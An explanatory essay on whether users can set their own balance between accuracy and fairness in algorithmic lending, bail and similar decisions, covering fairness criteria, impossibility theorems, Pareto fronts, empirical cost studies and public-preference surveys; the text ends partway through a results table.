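# Can users set their own balance between accuracy and fairness in AI decisions?

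## What it means to choose between accuracy and fairness

The accuracy–fairness trade-off arises when an organisation uses a machine learning model to help decide who gets a loan, an insurance policy, bail or medical care. The model predicts something about each person, such as whether they will repay a loan, and some of its predictions are wrong. These mistakes often fall more heavily on one group than on another. Developers can usually reduce that difference, but the adjusted model often makes more mistakes overall. Someone then has to judge how many extra mistakes a smaller difference is worth, which cannot be determined from data alone.

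At present, specialists mostly make this judgement. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) describe how AI researchers and developers usually choose the characteristics to protect, such as gender or age, then a fairness criterion (a mathematical condition that a model must meet to count as fair), and then a limit on how far the model may fall short of it. The people whose loans depend on the result rarely take part.

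In *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020), IBM researchers Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney observed that some fairness criteria conflict with one another and that meeting them often reduces accuracy or profit. They made an early case that developers should therefore find out how policy makers want to balance these goals, and then build the model to match. Their paper offers a rating method for learning these preferences and demonstrates it with made-up preferences in a hypothetical loan scenario, without involving any actual policy makers. If the criteria conflict, someone must choose between them, but it does not follow that policy makers are the right people to choose, or that anyone can state such a preference reliably.

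### From a score to a decision

A lending model typically gives each applicant a score, its estimate of the probability that they will repay. The bank sets a threshold, say 0.55, and approves everyone who scores above it. An approved applicant who defaults is a false positive, and a rejected applicant who would have repaid is a false negative. Raising the threshold gives the bank fewer bad loans but makes it reject more people who would have repaid. Lowering it does the opposite.

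Researchers usually express these errors as rates. The true positive rate is the share of good payers the bank approves, and the false negative rate is the share of good payers it refuses, so the two always add up to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of defaulters the bank approves. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, so it counts both errors equally. A real bank would weigh them differently. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 loan records widely used in fairness research, a bad loan costs five times what a good one earns.

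A "positive" prediction does not always mean a favourable one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In COMPAS, a positive prediction means "high risk", so the error that harms the defendant is the false positive, where the tool gives a high-risk rating to someone who does not reoffend. In lending, the error that harms the applicant is the false negative.

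### A bank with twenty applicants

*Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example in which a bank has ten applicants from a "regular" group and ten from a "protected" group. The bank approves everyone who scores above .55, the threshold that maximises its profit. The percentages in the example imply that six of the regular applicants and five of the protected applicants would repay.

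With this single threshold, the bank approves six regular applicants, five of whom are good payers, and five protected applicants, three of whom are good payers. It makes two mistakes in the regular group and four in the protected group. Six mistakes in twenty decisions give an accuracy of 70%. But a good payer has an 83% chance of getting the loan in the regular group and only a 60% chance in the protected group. The bank applies the same threshold to everyone, and the model doesn't need data on group membership for this gap to appear. The gap arises because the scores separate good payers from defaulters less cleanly in the protected group.

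Suppose the bank lowers the threshold to .30 for everyone. Now 80% of the protected group's good payers get a loan, close to the regular group's 83%. The bank also approves more people who will default, and its mistakes rise to nine. If it instead keeps .55 for the regular group and uses .30 only for the protected group, it makes seven mistakes.

| Threshold | Mistakes (regular + protected) | Accuracy | Good payers approved (regular / protected) |
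|---|---|---|---|
| .55 for everyone | 2 + 4 = 6 | 70% | 83% / 60% |
| .30 for everyone | 4 + 5 = 9 | 55% | 83% / 80% |
| .55 regular, .30 protected | 2 + 5 = 7 | 65% | 83% / 80% |

The fairness gap is how far a model is from meeting its fairness criterion, usually measured as a difference in rates between two groups. Here it is 23 percentage points with a threshold of .55 for everyone, and 3 points with either a threshold of .30 for everyone or separate thresholds for the two groups. Separate thresholds are better than .30 for everyone because they make two fewer mistakes with the same gap. Neither separate thresholds nor .55 for everyone is better on both measures, since .55 is more accurate but separate thresholds have a smaller gap. A model is on the Pareto front if no alternative does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

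Someone might still prefer a threshold of .30 for everyone, because separate thresholds can give two applicants who both score .40 different answers based on their group. Neither accuracy nor the fairness gap measures this difference in treatment. Mourali and colleagues call the opposing principle equal treatment, and warn that a bank that abandons it may face legal challenges.

### The main fairness criteria

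The example has used one fairness criterion so far, but several are in common use, and whether this bank counts as fair depends on which one you use. In the table below, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, Ŷ = 1 means the bank approves the application, and A is the applicant's group. Each pair of figures gives the regular group first, and all the figures are calculated from the counts in the example.

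| Criterion | What must be equal in both groups | .55 for everyone | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants approved: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A)$ | 60% / 50% | 60% / 80% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of good payers approved: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A)$ | 83% / 60% | 83% / 80% |
| Equalised odds | Share of good payers approved, and also share of defaulters approved: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A)$ | 83% / 60% and 25% / 40% | 83% / 80% and 25% / 80% |
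| Predictive parity | Share of approved applicants who repay: $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A)$ | 83% / 60% | 83% / 50% |

Separate thresholds nearly close the gap in equal opportunity but widen every other gap in the table. The bank now approves four of the five defaulters in the protected group, and half of its loans to that group default. Each group has only ten people, so one applicant changes an approval rate by ten percentage points, which exaggerates the size of these effects. Still, a request for the bank to be "fairer" is ambiguous unless it specifies which gap to reduce.

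Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires only that the bank approve both groups at the same rate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to it. A bank could satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages matched. It can also rule out a perfect model. In the example, a bank that knew exactly who would repay would approve 60% of one group and 50% of the other, and fail the test. Chouldechova thinks demographic parity suits hiring and university admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional numbers, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

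Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity as replacements. A perfectly accurate model can satisfy both. Equal opportunity is weaker because it protects only people who deserve the favourable decision. Predictive parity, which reflects the decision-maker's perspective, requires positive predictions to be correct equally often for every group. The company behind COMPAS defended its tool on this ground after ProPublica journalists criticised its unequal error rates.

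None of these criteria protects any particular person. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wanted one that would, and proposed individual fairness: similar people should receive similar treatment, whatever their group. Suppose that d(x, y) measures how different two applicants are for the purpose of a loan, from 0 for no difference to 1 for a complete one, and that the model gives each applicant a probability of approval, M. In the simplest version the condition is

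$$|M(x) - M(y)| \le d(x, y).$$

Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may have a 70% and a 78% chance of approval, but not 70% and 95%. An ordinary threshold can break this rule, because a tiny difference in score may separate certain approval from certain refusal. The rule depends entirely on the distance measure. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to be public and open to revision, and expected that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. According to Luo and colleagues, developers seldom use individual fairness in high-stakes settings because they lack a good general method for measuring how similar two people are.

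### Three choices inside the trade-off

"How much accuracy would you give up for fairness?" combines three questions, and a person can have a firm view on one of them and none on the others.

One choice is which fairness criterion to use. Luo and colleagues cite a count of 109 proposed fairness measures, more than twenty of which are widely used.

Another choice is which groups to compare. The example assumes two. Anti-discrimination law lists protected characteristics, which in Britain include age, gender and race, but developers sometimes add others that may stand in for a protected one, such as being a foreign worker. The choice affects accuracy and other people, because a change that narrows the gap between men and women may widen the gap between young and old.

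The last choice is how much accuracy to give up. A person can set a fairness tolerance, the largest gap they will allow, and accept whatever accuracy results. Or they can set a trade-off weight, which is how much a reduction in the gap counts against a loss of accuracy. Moving the bank from a single threshold of .55 to separate thresholds lowers accuracy by 5 points and the equal-opportunity gap by 20. So anyone who values a one-point reduction in the gap more than a quarter of a point of accuracy should make the move. Members of the public do weigh the two against each other. In surveys by Mourali and colleagues, support for the fairer model fell steeply as the loss of accuracy grew.

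These choices are hard to keep apart, even for specialists. A common convention, taken from US employment guidelines, asks that one group's approval rate be at least 80% of the other's. This sets a tolerance, but it also builds in demographic parity. The bank's original rule passes because 50% is about 83% of 60%, even though good payers in the protected group are much worse off. Separate thresholds fail because the regular group's 60% approval rate is only 75% of the protected group's 80%. Zhang and colleagues discard every model outside this range before they consult anyone's preferences. At this bank, that filter would remove separate thresholds and keep a threshold of .30 for everyone, which has the same equal-opportunity gap and makes two more mistakes.

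The loss of accuracy is not entirely fixed either, because a bank can spend money on a better model than the one in the example. Hardt and colleagues expected their criteria to encourage this, since a bank that predicts poorly for one group would now bear the cost itself. In *"Un"Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Fu, Aseri and colleagues use an economic model to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that a profit-maximising firm under an equal-opportunity rule gains less from accuracy and therefore invests less in it, and that in a risky market it may approve fewer people from both groups. Their result is theoretical and depends on the assumption that the firm's model separates good applicants from bad ones less well in the protected group.

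### Who counts as a user

The word "user" covers at least four kinds of people. The deployer is the organisation, such as a bank, that uses the system to make decisions. *Recital 13* of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for private use, and adds that the system may also affect other people. Often an individual decision-maker inside or alongside the deployer, such as a loan officer or a judge, sees the model's output and acts on it.

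Then there is the affected person, about whom the system makes a decision. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same term and separates these people from AI experts and regulators. Other papers call them users. The "end-users" in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2022) are people subject to loan decisions, who in everyday language do not use the system. Finally there are members of the public, who may never apply for the loan but live under the laws and institutions that permit the system.

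People with a stake in a decision want different things from it. In Zhang and colleagues' bail example, a defendant wants not to be jailed by mistake, a judge worries most about releasing someone who will flee or commit another crime, and society may care whether the system is biased against disadvantaged groups. Zhang and colleagues use the term "policy maker" without settling whose view should win. In their loan scenario, the policy maker supplies the bank's profit on a good loan ($2,000) and its loss on a bad one ($10,000), so the scenario takes the deployer's point of view. When they return to bail at the end of the paper, they want to combine the views of judges and citizens.

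### Human-in-the-loop fairness

Researchers use the phrase "human-in-the-loop fairness" for methods in which people's judgements about fairness change the model itself. Nakao and colleagues built a prototype that showed people without technical training why a model had made its loan predictions, and let them change the weight it gave to each feature. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) asked lay people to mark individual loan decisions as fair or unfair. They then retrained a global model on everyone's answers and a personal model on each participant's own answers. A bank could hardly run dozens of personal models on the same applicant, so the personal models are more useful for finding out what each person considers fair than for setting lending policy.

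Choosing between accuracy and fairness is easy to confuse with human oversight, in which a person reviews individual decisions. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. An annotated edition of *Article 14* gives 2 December 2027 as the date the rule starts to apply to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III. If the threshold for a loan is .55, a loan officer with this power can approve an applicant who scored .40, but the next applicant with that score will be refused unless the officer steps in again. Lowering the threshold or retraining the model affects how the system decides for everyone who applies afterwards, including people who weren't consulted.

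## What the mathematics forces and what it leaves to choice

Changing a threshold or retraining a model can bring a system closer to one fairness criterion, but can rarely make it satisfy all of them. The obstacle is that groups can differ in their base rate, the share of people who have the outcome the model predicts. In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, as far as arrest records show. When base rates differ like this, some criteria cannot be met together, however the developer builds the model.

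### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova expresses the conflict as an equation with four quantities. For a tool that rates defendants as high or low risk, they are:

- p, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, which predictive parity equalises: the share of people with a high-risk rating who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
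- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk.

The equation follows from counting people. A group of N defendants contains pN reoffenders. The tool rates a share 1 − FNR of them high risk, which makes pN(1 − FNR) true positives. For every correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

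$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are identical and only p/(1 − p) differs. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate. Here are two groups of 3,000 people, with a PPV of .6 and an FNR of .35 in both:

| | Base rate .5 | Base rate .4 |
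|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 975 | 780 |
| Non-reoffenders | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 650 | 520 |
| PPV | 975 / 1,625 = 60% | 780 / 1,300 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 650 / 1,500 = 43% | 520 / 1,800 = 29% |

Among people who would not reoffend, those in the first group are one and a half times as likely as those in the second to be rated high-risk. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a better algorithm would have the same ratio if its PPV and FNR were each equal across the two groups.

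The tool must give up at least one of the three equalities. Chouldechova considers keeping PPV equal and lowering the false positive rate of Black defendants to that of white defendants. In the COMPAS data, this would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%, so the tool would miss most of those who go on to reoffend. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ. In the table above, setting the false positive rate to 36% in both groups while keeping the false negative rate at 35% would put PPV at 64% in one group and 55% in the other. A high-risk rating would then be less reliable evidence about people in the second group.

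The equation rules out exact equality but leaves a lot of room for compromise. If PPV is 62% in the first group and 57% in the second, the gap in false positive rates falls from 14 points to 7. Someone who can tolerate gaps of a few points on several criteria has many more models to choose from than someone who insists on no gap in one of them.

There are two exceptions. With equal base rates, the first factor is the same for both groups and the conflict disappears. With perfect prediction there are no errors to distribute. (Strictly, it is enough that the tool never wrongly rates anyone high risk, since a PPV of 1 makes both false positive rates zero.)

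Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. The first of their three conditions is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 30% of the people in each group who get a score of 30% should turn out to have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome should get the same average score in each group, and the third is that the same should hold for people who do not have it. All three can be met only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The paper also proves that coming very close to meeting all three requires data very close to one of these two exceptions. The theorem applies to human judges as well as algorithms because it does not depend on how the scores are produced.

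Demographic parity adds another conflict. The share of a group that the tool rates high risk is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR. If both error rates are equal across groups, the difference between the two shares is

$$(p_1 - p_2)(1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}).$$

A tool that satisfies equalised odds flags two groups at the same overall rate only if their base rates are equal or if it flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate, which would give it no predictive value. So a tool with any predictive value cannot satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity when base rates differ. None of these results favours one criterion over another, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one.

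### The Pareto front

Once someone has picked a criterion, they can ask how much accuracy it costs. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, call a model off the Pareto front dominated, because some alternative beats it on one measure without losing on the other. Five invented models show why a preference matters only along the front:

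| Model | Accuracy | Fairness gap (points) | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 18 | Yes |
| B | 83% | 9 | Yes |
| C | 81% | 11 | No: B is better on both |
| D | 79% | 4 | Yes |
| E | 72% | 1 | Yes |

Anyone who cares only about these two measures should choose B over C, whatever their values. The choice among the other four models depends on how much a person values each measure. Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by 1 point and the gap by 9 points, a loss of about 0.1 points of accuracy per point of gap removed. That ratio rises to 0.8 from B to D and 2.3 from D to E. Someone with a trade-off weight of 0.5 (willing to give up half a point of accuracy per point of gap) should stop at B. Someone with a fairness tolerance of 5 points should take D, the most accurate model within that limit.

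Which models are on the front depends on which criteria the table includes. If C were the only model simple enough to explain to applicants, someone could sensibly choose it, and the table would need a column for explainability.

The front also depends on the data. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a rule can have perfect accuracy on one dataset and no gap on another by memorising the people in them. Such a rule would appear to dominate every model that does not memorise, but it would be worthless for assessing new applicants. Developers therefore have to estimate the front on records they did not use to build or select the models.

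### How much accuracy fairness costs

Along the Pareto front, more fairness means less accuracy by definition. How steep the front is, and whether the systems people use are on it, are empirical questions.

Mathematics alone places only a loose limit on combining accuracy with fairness. Hardt and colleagues objected that even a perfect model fails demographic parity when base rates differ, so meeting that criterion requires some mistakes. But with two equally large groups and base rates of .5 and .4, a perfect model would need to change only 5% of its decisions. It would still be 95% accurate, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this and conclude that the limit seldom matters in practice, because it only applies to models that are already extremely accurate. However, their proof assumes that someone can see the outcomes in advance. It shows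 that a fairer and equally accurate set of decisions exists, but a developer may not be able to learn it from the available data.

The best-known evidence that fairness can be nearly free comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or projects:

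- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- housing inspections in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- a hypothetical scheme to help 1,000 school funding appeals on the DonorsChoose website.

They measured accuracy as precision, the share of those selected who had the need, and fairness as the ratio of true positive rates between groups, which is a test of equal opportunity. Before any adjustment, the Kansas model reached white people in need at a rate at least 50% higher than others, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group, kept the total number of places fixed, and tested the result on later data. Disparities shrank considerably, while precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four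 programmes.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that when places are scarce, the threshold is high and many people just above and just below it are in real need, so selecting some from one group instead of another loses little accuracy. They expected larger losses where more people are selected, or where the model predicts much worse for one group. Ordinary lending can have both features, so their finding does not automatically apply to it.

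Newer measurements on standard datasets vary widely. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) compared ordinary and fairness-constrained models on five datasets and found accuracy differences of at most 6 points. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) found a loss of accuracy on all four datasets it tested, and the loss grew as the fairness target moved further from the ordinary model's starting point. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports that halving the demographic parity gap lowered accuracy by about 2% on Adult, a dataset for predicting income from US census records. On COMPAS, the same paper found some models that reduced the gap by up to a third with almost no loss of accuracy, but elsewhere on the trade-off curve, small improvements in fairness lowered accuracy by nearly 33%.

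The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the dataset. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) used one standard tool to adjust the thresholds of three models that predict which law students will pass the bar exam. The adjustment cut the demographic parity gap by 96% to 97% in all three, but accuracy fell by 15.9 points in one model, 14.8 in another and only 1.0 in the third. Some of that loss may be unrelated to fairness, because the adjusted models were optimized for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to those who pass and those who fail, while the originals used a default threshold. Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects.

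The gap is sometimes a poor measurement because some groups are very small. In Narla's COMPAS test data, one model had an equalised odds gap of 100 points, the largest possible. The test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and a few predictions about them produced that figure. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people reduced the gap to about 30 points.

Outside yes-or-no decisions, accuracy and fairness can improve together. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, examined 26 million US home sales. Counties tax homes on their estimated value and tend to overestimate cheap homes and underestimate expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too large a share of the tax. The researchers built two models for each of 2,059 counties, one using three facts about each property and the other using as many as the data allowed.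 The extra information significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. Adding census data about neighbourhoods to the counties' existing valuations produced significant changes in 238 of 1,619 counties, with both measures improving in 229 and a trade-off in nine.

This does not contradict the studies that found a trade-off. Smith and colleagues gave their models more information, while the other studies took the information as fixed and imposed a constraint. A county with crude valuations is well inside the front, like model C in the table, and can improve on both measures until it reaches the front. But valuations can also become more accurate and less fair at once. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed against their valuations four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals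 therefore corrected real errors, but mostly those that hurt owners of expensive homes.

The evidence suggests that a gap between groups can often be narrowed with little loss of accuracy, but that removing it entirely sometimes reduces accuracy a great deal. It does not establish a general rate at which accuracy is lost as the gap narrows. Anyone who asks people how much accuracy they would give up should first measure the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that the system in question can achieve, because a preference for a trade-off that the system cannot offer is of no use.

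### Equally accurate models

The first reductions in unfairness can come with little loss of accuracy, partly because training involves chance. The same method, run twice on different random samples of the same data, produces two models that may be equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about 4 million models on income, employment and mortgage data. The gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20 points across models that used the same method and dataset, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. In most cases, picking the model with the smallest gap reduced accuracy only slightly. The largest loss was about 5 points, for one method on the mortgage data. After about 60 models, each additional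 one could be expected to reduce the gap by only hundredths of a point. These results matter for US discrimination law, which can hold a firm liable for ignoring a less discriminatory alternative that serves its business equally well.

Sceptics doubt that such searches achieve much in practice, and the experiment partly supports them. Hays and colleagues drew samples of only 3,000 records, and they expect models to vary less when a lender trains on hundreds of thousands. If a developer trains 100 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap, part of its advantage may also be luck and disappear with new applicants. Laufer and colleagues tested this on the Adult data by selecting a model on one set of records and checking it on another. The gap still fell on average, with no loss of performance, but the more models they tried, the less likely they were to pick the one that was really best.

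Multiplicity reduces the number of hard choices without eliminating them. Once a developer has found the fairest of many equally accurate models, they are at or near the front, and narrowing the gap any further reduces accuracy. The choice among equally accurate models also affects individuals, because two such models can give the same applicant opposite answers. When a bank switches from one to the other, someone can be refused a loan they would have received, even though neither overall accuracy nor the gap gets worse.

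### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All these measurements compare predictions with recorded outcomes, known as labels, and the records may be wrong. COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but the data contain only arrests. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the year she cites. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the recorded base rates will differ even if both groups reoffend at the same rate.

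An invented case shows the effect on accuracy. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and 400 in each group reoffend. The police arrest 300 of the reoffenders in the first group and 200 in the second. Model X predicts arrest perfectly, and Model Y predicts reoffending perfectly.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against arrest records | 100% | 85% |
| Accuracy against real reoffending | 85% | 100% |
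| People rated high risk (first / second group) | 30% / 20% | 40% / 40% |

Moving from X to Y closes the 10-point gap and raises accuracy by 15 points, but a developer who sees only the arrest records would conclude that it lowers accuracy by 15 points.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that something like this is true of COMPAS. They cite evidence that US arrests are racially biased; for example, Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. When they imposed demographic parity on a model trained on COMPAS data, measured accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for others. They maintain that this is not a real loss, because the model was scored against a biased target.

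Their experiment supports their case less strongly than their argument does. They appear to measure accuracy as agreement with COMPAS's own risk categories, so a drop in accuracy mainly shows that the new model disagrees with COMPAS. They also checked predictions against follow-up data on reoffending, and total errors rose from 321 to 424. Those data are arrest records too, so the increase does not refute their case, but it does make their case depend on the evidence about policing.

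According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, Sam Corbett-Davies and other critics of fairness constraints accept that arrest data are biased, but argue that meeting the common fairness criteria still sacrifices some public safety in theory. Black defendants in the data are more likely to have prior arrests, which the critics regard as a real indicator of risk. Demographic parity, however, corrects the bias in the invented case only because both groups really do reoffend at the same rate. If the real rates differed, it would overcorrect or undercorrect. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that no reliable figures exist on who commits crimes, as opposed to who gets arrested. Knowing that labels are biased is therefore a good reason to distrust the measured loss from fairness constraints, but it does not reveal the true loss.

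The problem takes another form in lending. A default is a more objective event than an arrest, but a bank can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a fairer model would affect those applicants most.

### Levelling down

Even a correctly measured gap does not show how well either group is treated. Suppose a bank approves 80% of good payers in one group and 60% in another. It could close the gap by approving 80%, 70% or 60% of good payers in both groups. At 60%, nobody in the disadvantaged group gains, and some good payers in the other group lose their loans. Philosophers call this levelling down. It can happen without anyone wanting it, because a limit on the gap restricts only the difference between the groups, and a developer who maximises accuracy within that limit will choose whichever option causes the fewest mistakes.

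In Narla's example using records from Lending Club, an online lender, the original model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the adjustment the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. But the adjusted model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4%, when only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. If the lender refused everyone the model flagged, all income groups, including the poorest, would be far worse off than before. As with the law school results, some of this shift comes from the switch to balanced accuracy.

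A gap can also close in the opposite direction. In an earlier study of US mortgage applications that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai summarise, a fairness constraint cut the difference in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 points to 1.5. Approvals of Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of others rose from 148,611 to 157,679. Overall accuracy fell by about 3 points and the false positive rate rose by 362%. The model had learned from lenders' past decisions, so a false positive was an applicant the model approved but a lender had turned down. No one knows whether those applicants would have repaid. If many would not have, lenders and the borrowers who defaulted would bear the cost.

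Neither pattern is possible when the number of places is fixed, as with the 500 places in the Kansas outreach programme. Each person the fairer model adds to the list displaces someone else, so one group can gain places only if the other loses them.

The Lending Club and mortgage models would look equally successful to someone who saw only the gap between groups. Telling them apart requires seeing each group's rate before and after the change. Even a fairness tolerance of zero permits levelling down, so a user who objects to it has to set a separate requirement, such as a minimum approval rate for good payers in every group.

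## How much accuracy people would give up for fairness

A developer who has measured the Pareto front can offer several models, each slightly fairer and slightly less accurate than the last. Three survey experiments have asked American adults to make choices of this kind, and the results seem to conflict. In one, most people preferred the fairer algorithm as long as it was only slightly less accurate. In another, people cared less about the gap between groups than about any other measure of performance. In the third, about three-quarters chose accuracy and accepted the bias. Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions.

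### Two algorithms, one of them fairer

In August 2023, Mourali and colleagues surveyed a sample of 1,975 people matched to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature influences the choice. Participants chose between an "Equal Treatment Algorithm", which ignores group membership and is more accurate, and an "Equal Impact Algorithm", which evens out the results between groups but is less accurate. Each person made four choices each about lending, insurance and healthcare. Participants chose the Equal Impact Algorithm in 53.5% of the 23,700 choices.

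The loss of accuracy had the largest effect. The table shows the probability that someone chose the equal-impact algorithm, in this experiment and in a smaller follow-up.

| Accuracy loss (points) | Main experiment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | not tested | .83 |
| 5 | .65 | .68 |
| 10 | .56 | .38 |
| 15 | not tested | .15 |
| 20 | .39 | dropped |

A larger disparity, by contrast, made people more likely to choose the equal-impact algorithm. The probability was .47 when the more accurate algorithm misclassified the disadvantaged group 5% more often, .53 at 10%, and .61 at 20%. The other features had little or no effect. Support was 4 points higher when the disadvantaged group was people of colour than when it was women, and 3 points higher when a refusal had severe consequences. It made no difference whether the loan or treatment was scarce.

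Mourali and colleagues doubted that everyone had understood the numbers. When an algorithm was described as "20% more likely" to misclassify women, it was unclear which mistakes it made and whether the difference was 20 percentage points or a fifth. So they ran the follow-up with 594 people who had all passed a comprehension test, and described a single loan decision in counts of people. The more accurate algorithm always classified 90 out of 100 applicants correctly. In the version with the largest gap, it wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the equal-impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in both groups. Each participant saw one size of gap (4, 10 or 20 points) and made five choices, with the equal-impact algorithm's accuracy ranging from 88% down to 70%. A typing error in the 70% condition gave some participants a refusal rate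 of 917%, so the researchers dropped that condition from their main analysis.

### The point of indifference

Somewhere between a loss of 5 points and a loss of 10, the average participant in the follow-up is equally likely to choose either algorithm. To locate that point, convert the probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero when p is .5. On this scale support falls by about a quarter of a unit for every extra point of accuracy lost, across the whole range tested, so a straight line between two results is a reasonable guide. The log-odds are 0.75 at a loss of 5 points and −0.49 at a loss of 10, so they reach zero at

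$$5 + 5 \times \frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.49} \approx 8 \text{ points}.$$

The same calculation for the main experiment gives 13 to 14 points. I would put more weight on the follow-up because its participants knew more precisely what they were choosing, but its figure of 8 points is an average over three sizes of gap.

The published coefficients of the follow-up allow a separate estimate for each gap:

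| Gap removed (points) | Accuracy loss at indifference (points) | Accuracy given up per point of gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.6 |

People gave up more accuracy to remove a larger gap, but less per point of the gap. If this pattern is real, no single trade-off weight describes the average participant. The pattern may be partly an artefact, because everyone saw the same series of accuracy losses whatever the gap, and some people may simply have stopped accepting losses somewhere in the middle of the series. The estimates also assume that the gap and the loss influence people independently, but a model without that assumption fitted the data better on one statistical test.

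The bank would bear most of the loss in accuracy that participants accepted. In the version with the 20-point gap, both algorithms wrongly refuse an average of 15 in every 100 qualified people (if as many men as women qualify), so the lost accuracy comes entirely from extra loans to people who default. If half of all applicants would repay, the more accurate algorithm approves 5% of those who would default, and an equal-impact algorithm that is 10 points less accurate approves 25% of them. The survey told participants that the bank's repayment rates and profits depend on accuracy.

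Some participants may also have chosen the equal-treatment algorithm on principle, whatever its accuracy. Support fell steeply as the accuracy loss grew, which shows that accuracy matters a great deal to many people. But the experiment can't show whether a participant made any one choice on principle or after weighing fairness against accuracy.

### Fairness as one figure among several

For *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) asked 9,030 US adults in 2022 to compare ten pairs of decision-makers, either judges and algorithms deciding on bail or bank managers and algorithms deciding on loans. A table showed the rate of crime or loan default resulting from each one's decisions, and its false positive rates for white people and for minorities. In both scenarios, a false positive is the error that harms the individual, such as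 refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it. Respondents were not asked directly to choose between accuracy and fairness.

The introduction to the survey explained that unequal false positive rates raise concerns about race-based discrimination. The table did not display the gap itself, however, so participants who cared about it had to subtract one rate from the other. Bansak and Paulson then estimated how much each measure changed a decision-maker's chance of being the one chosen:

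| Effect of a one-point increase in | Bail (percentage points) | Loans (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| False positive rate for minorities | −0.8 | −3.6 |
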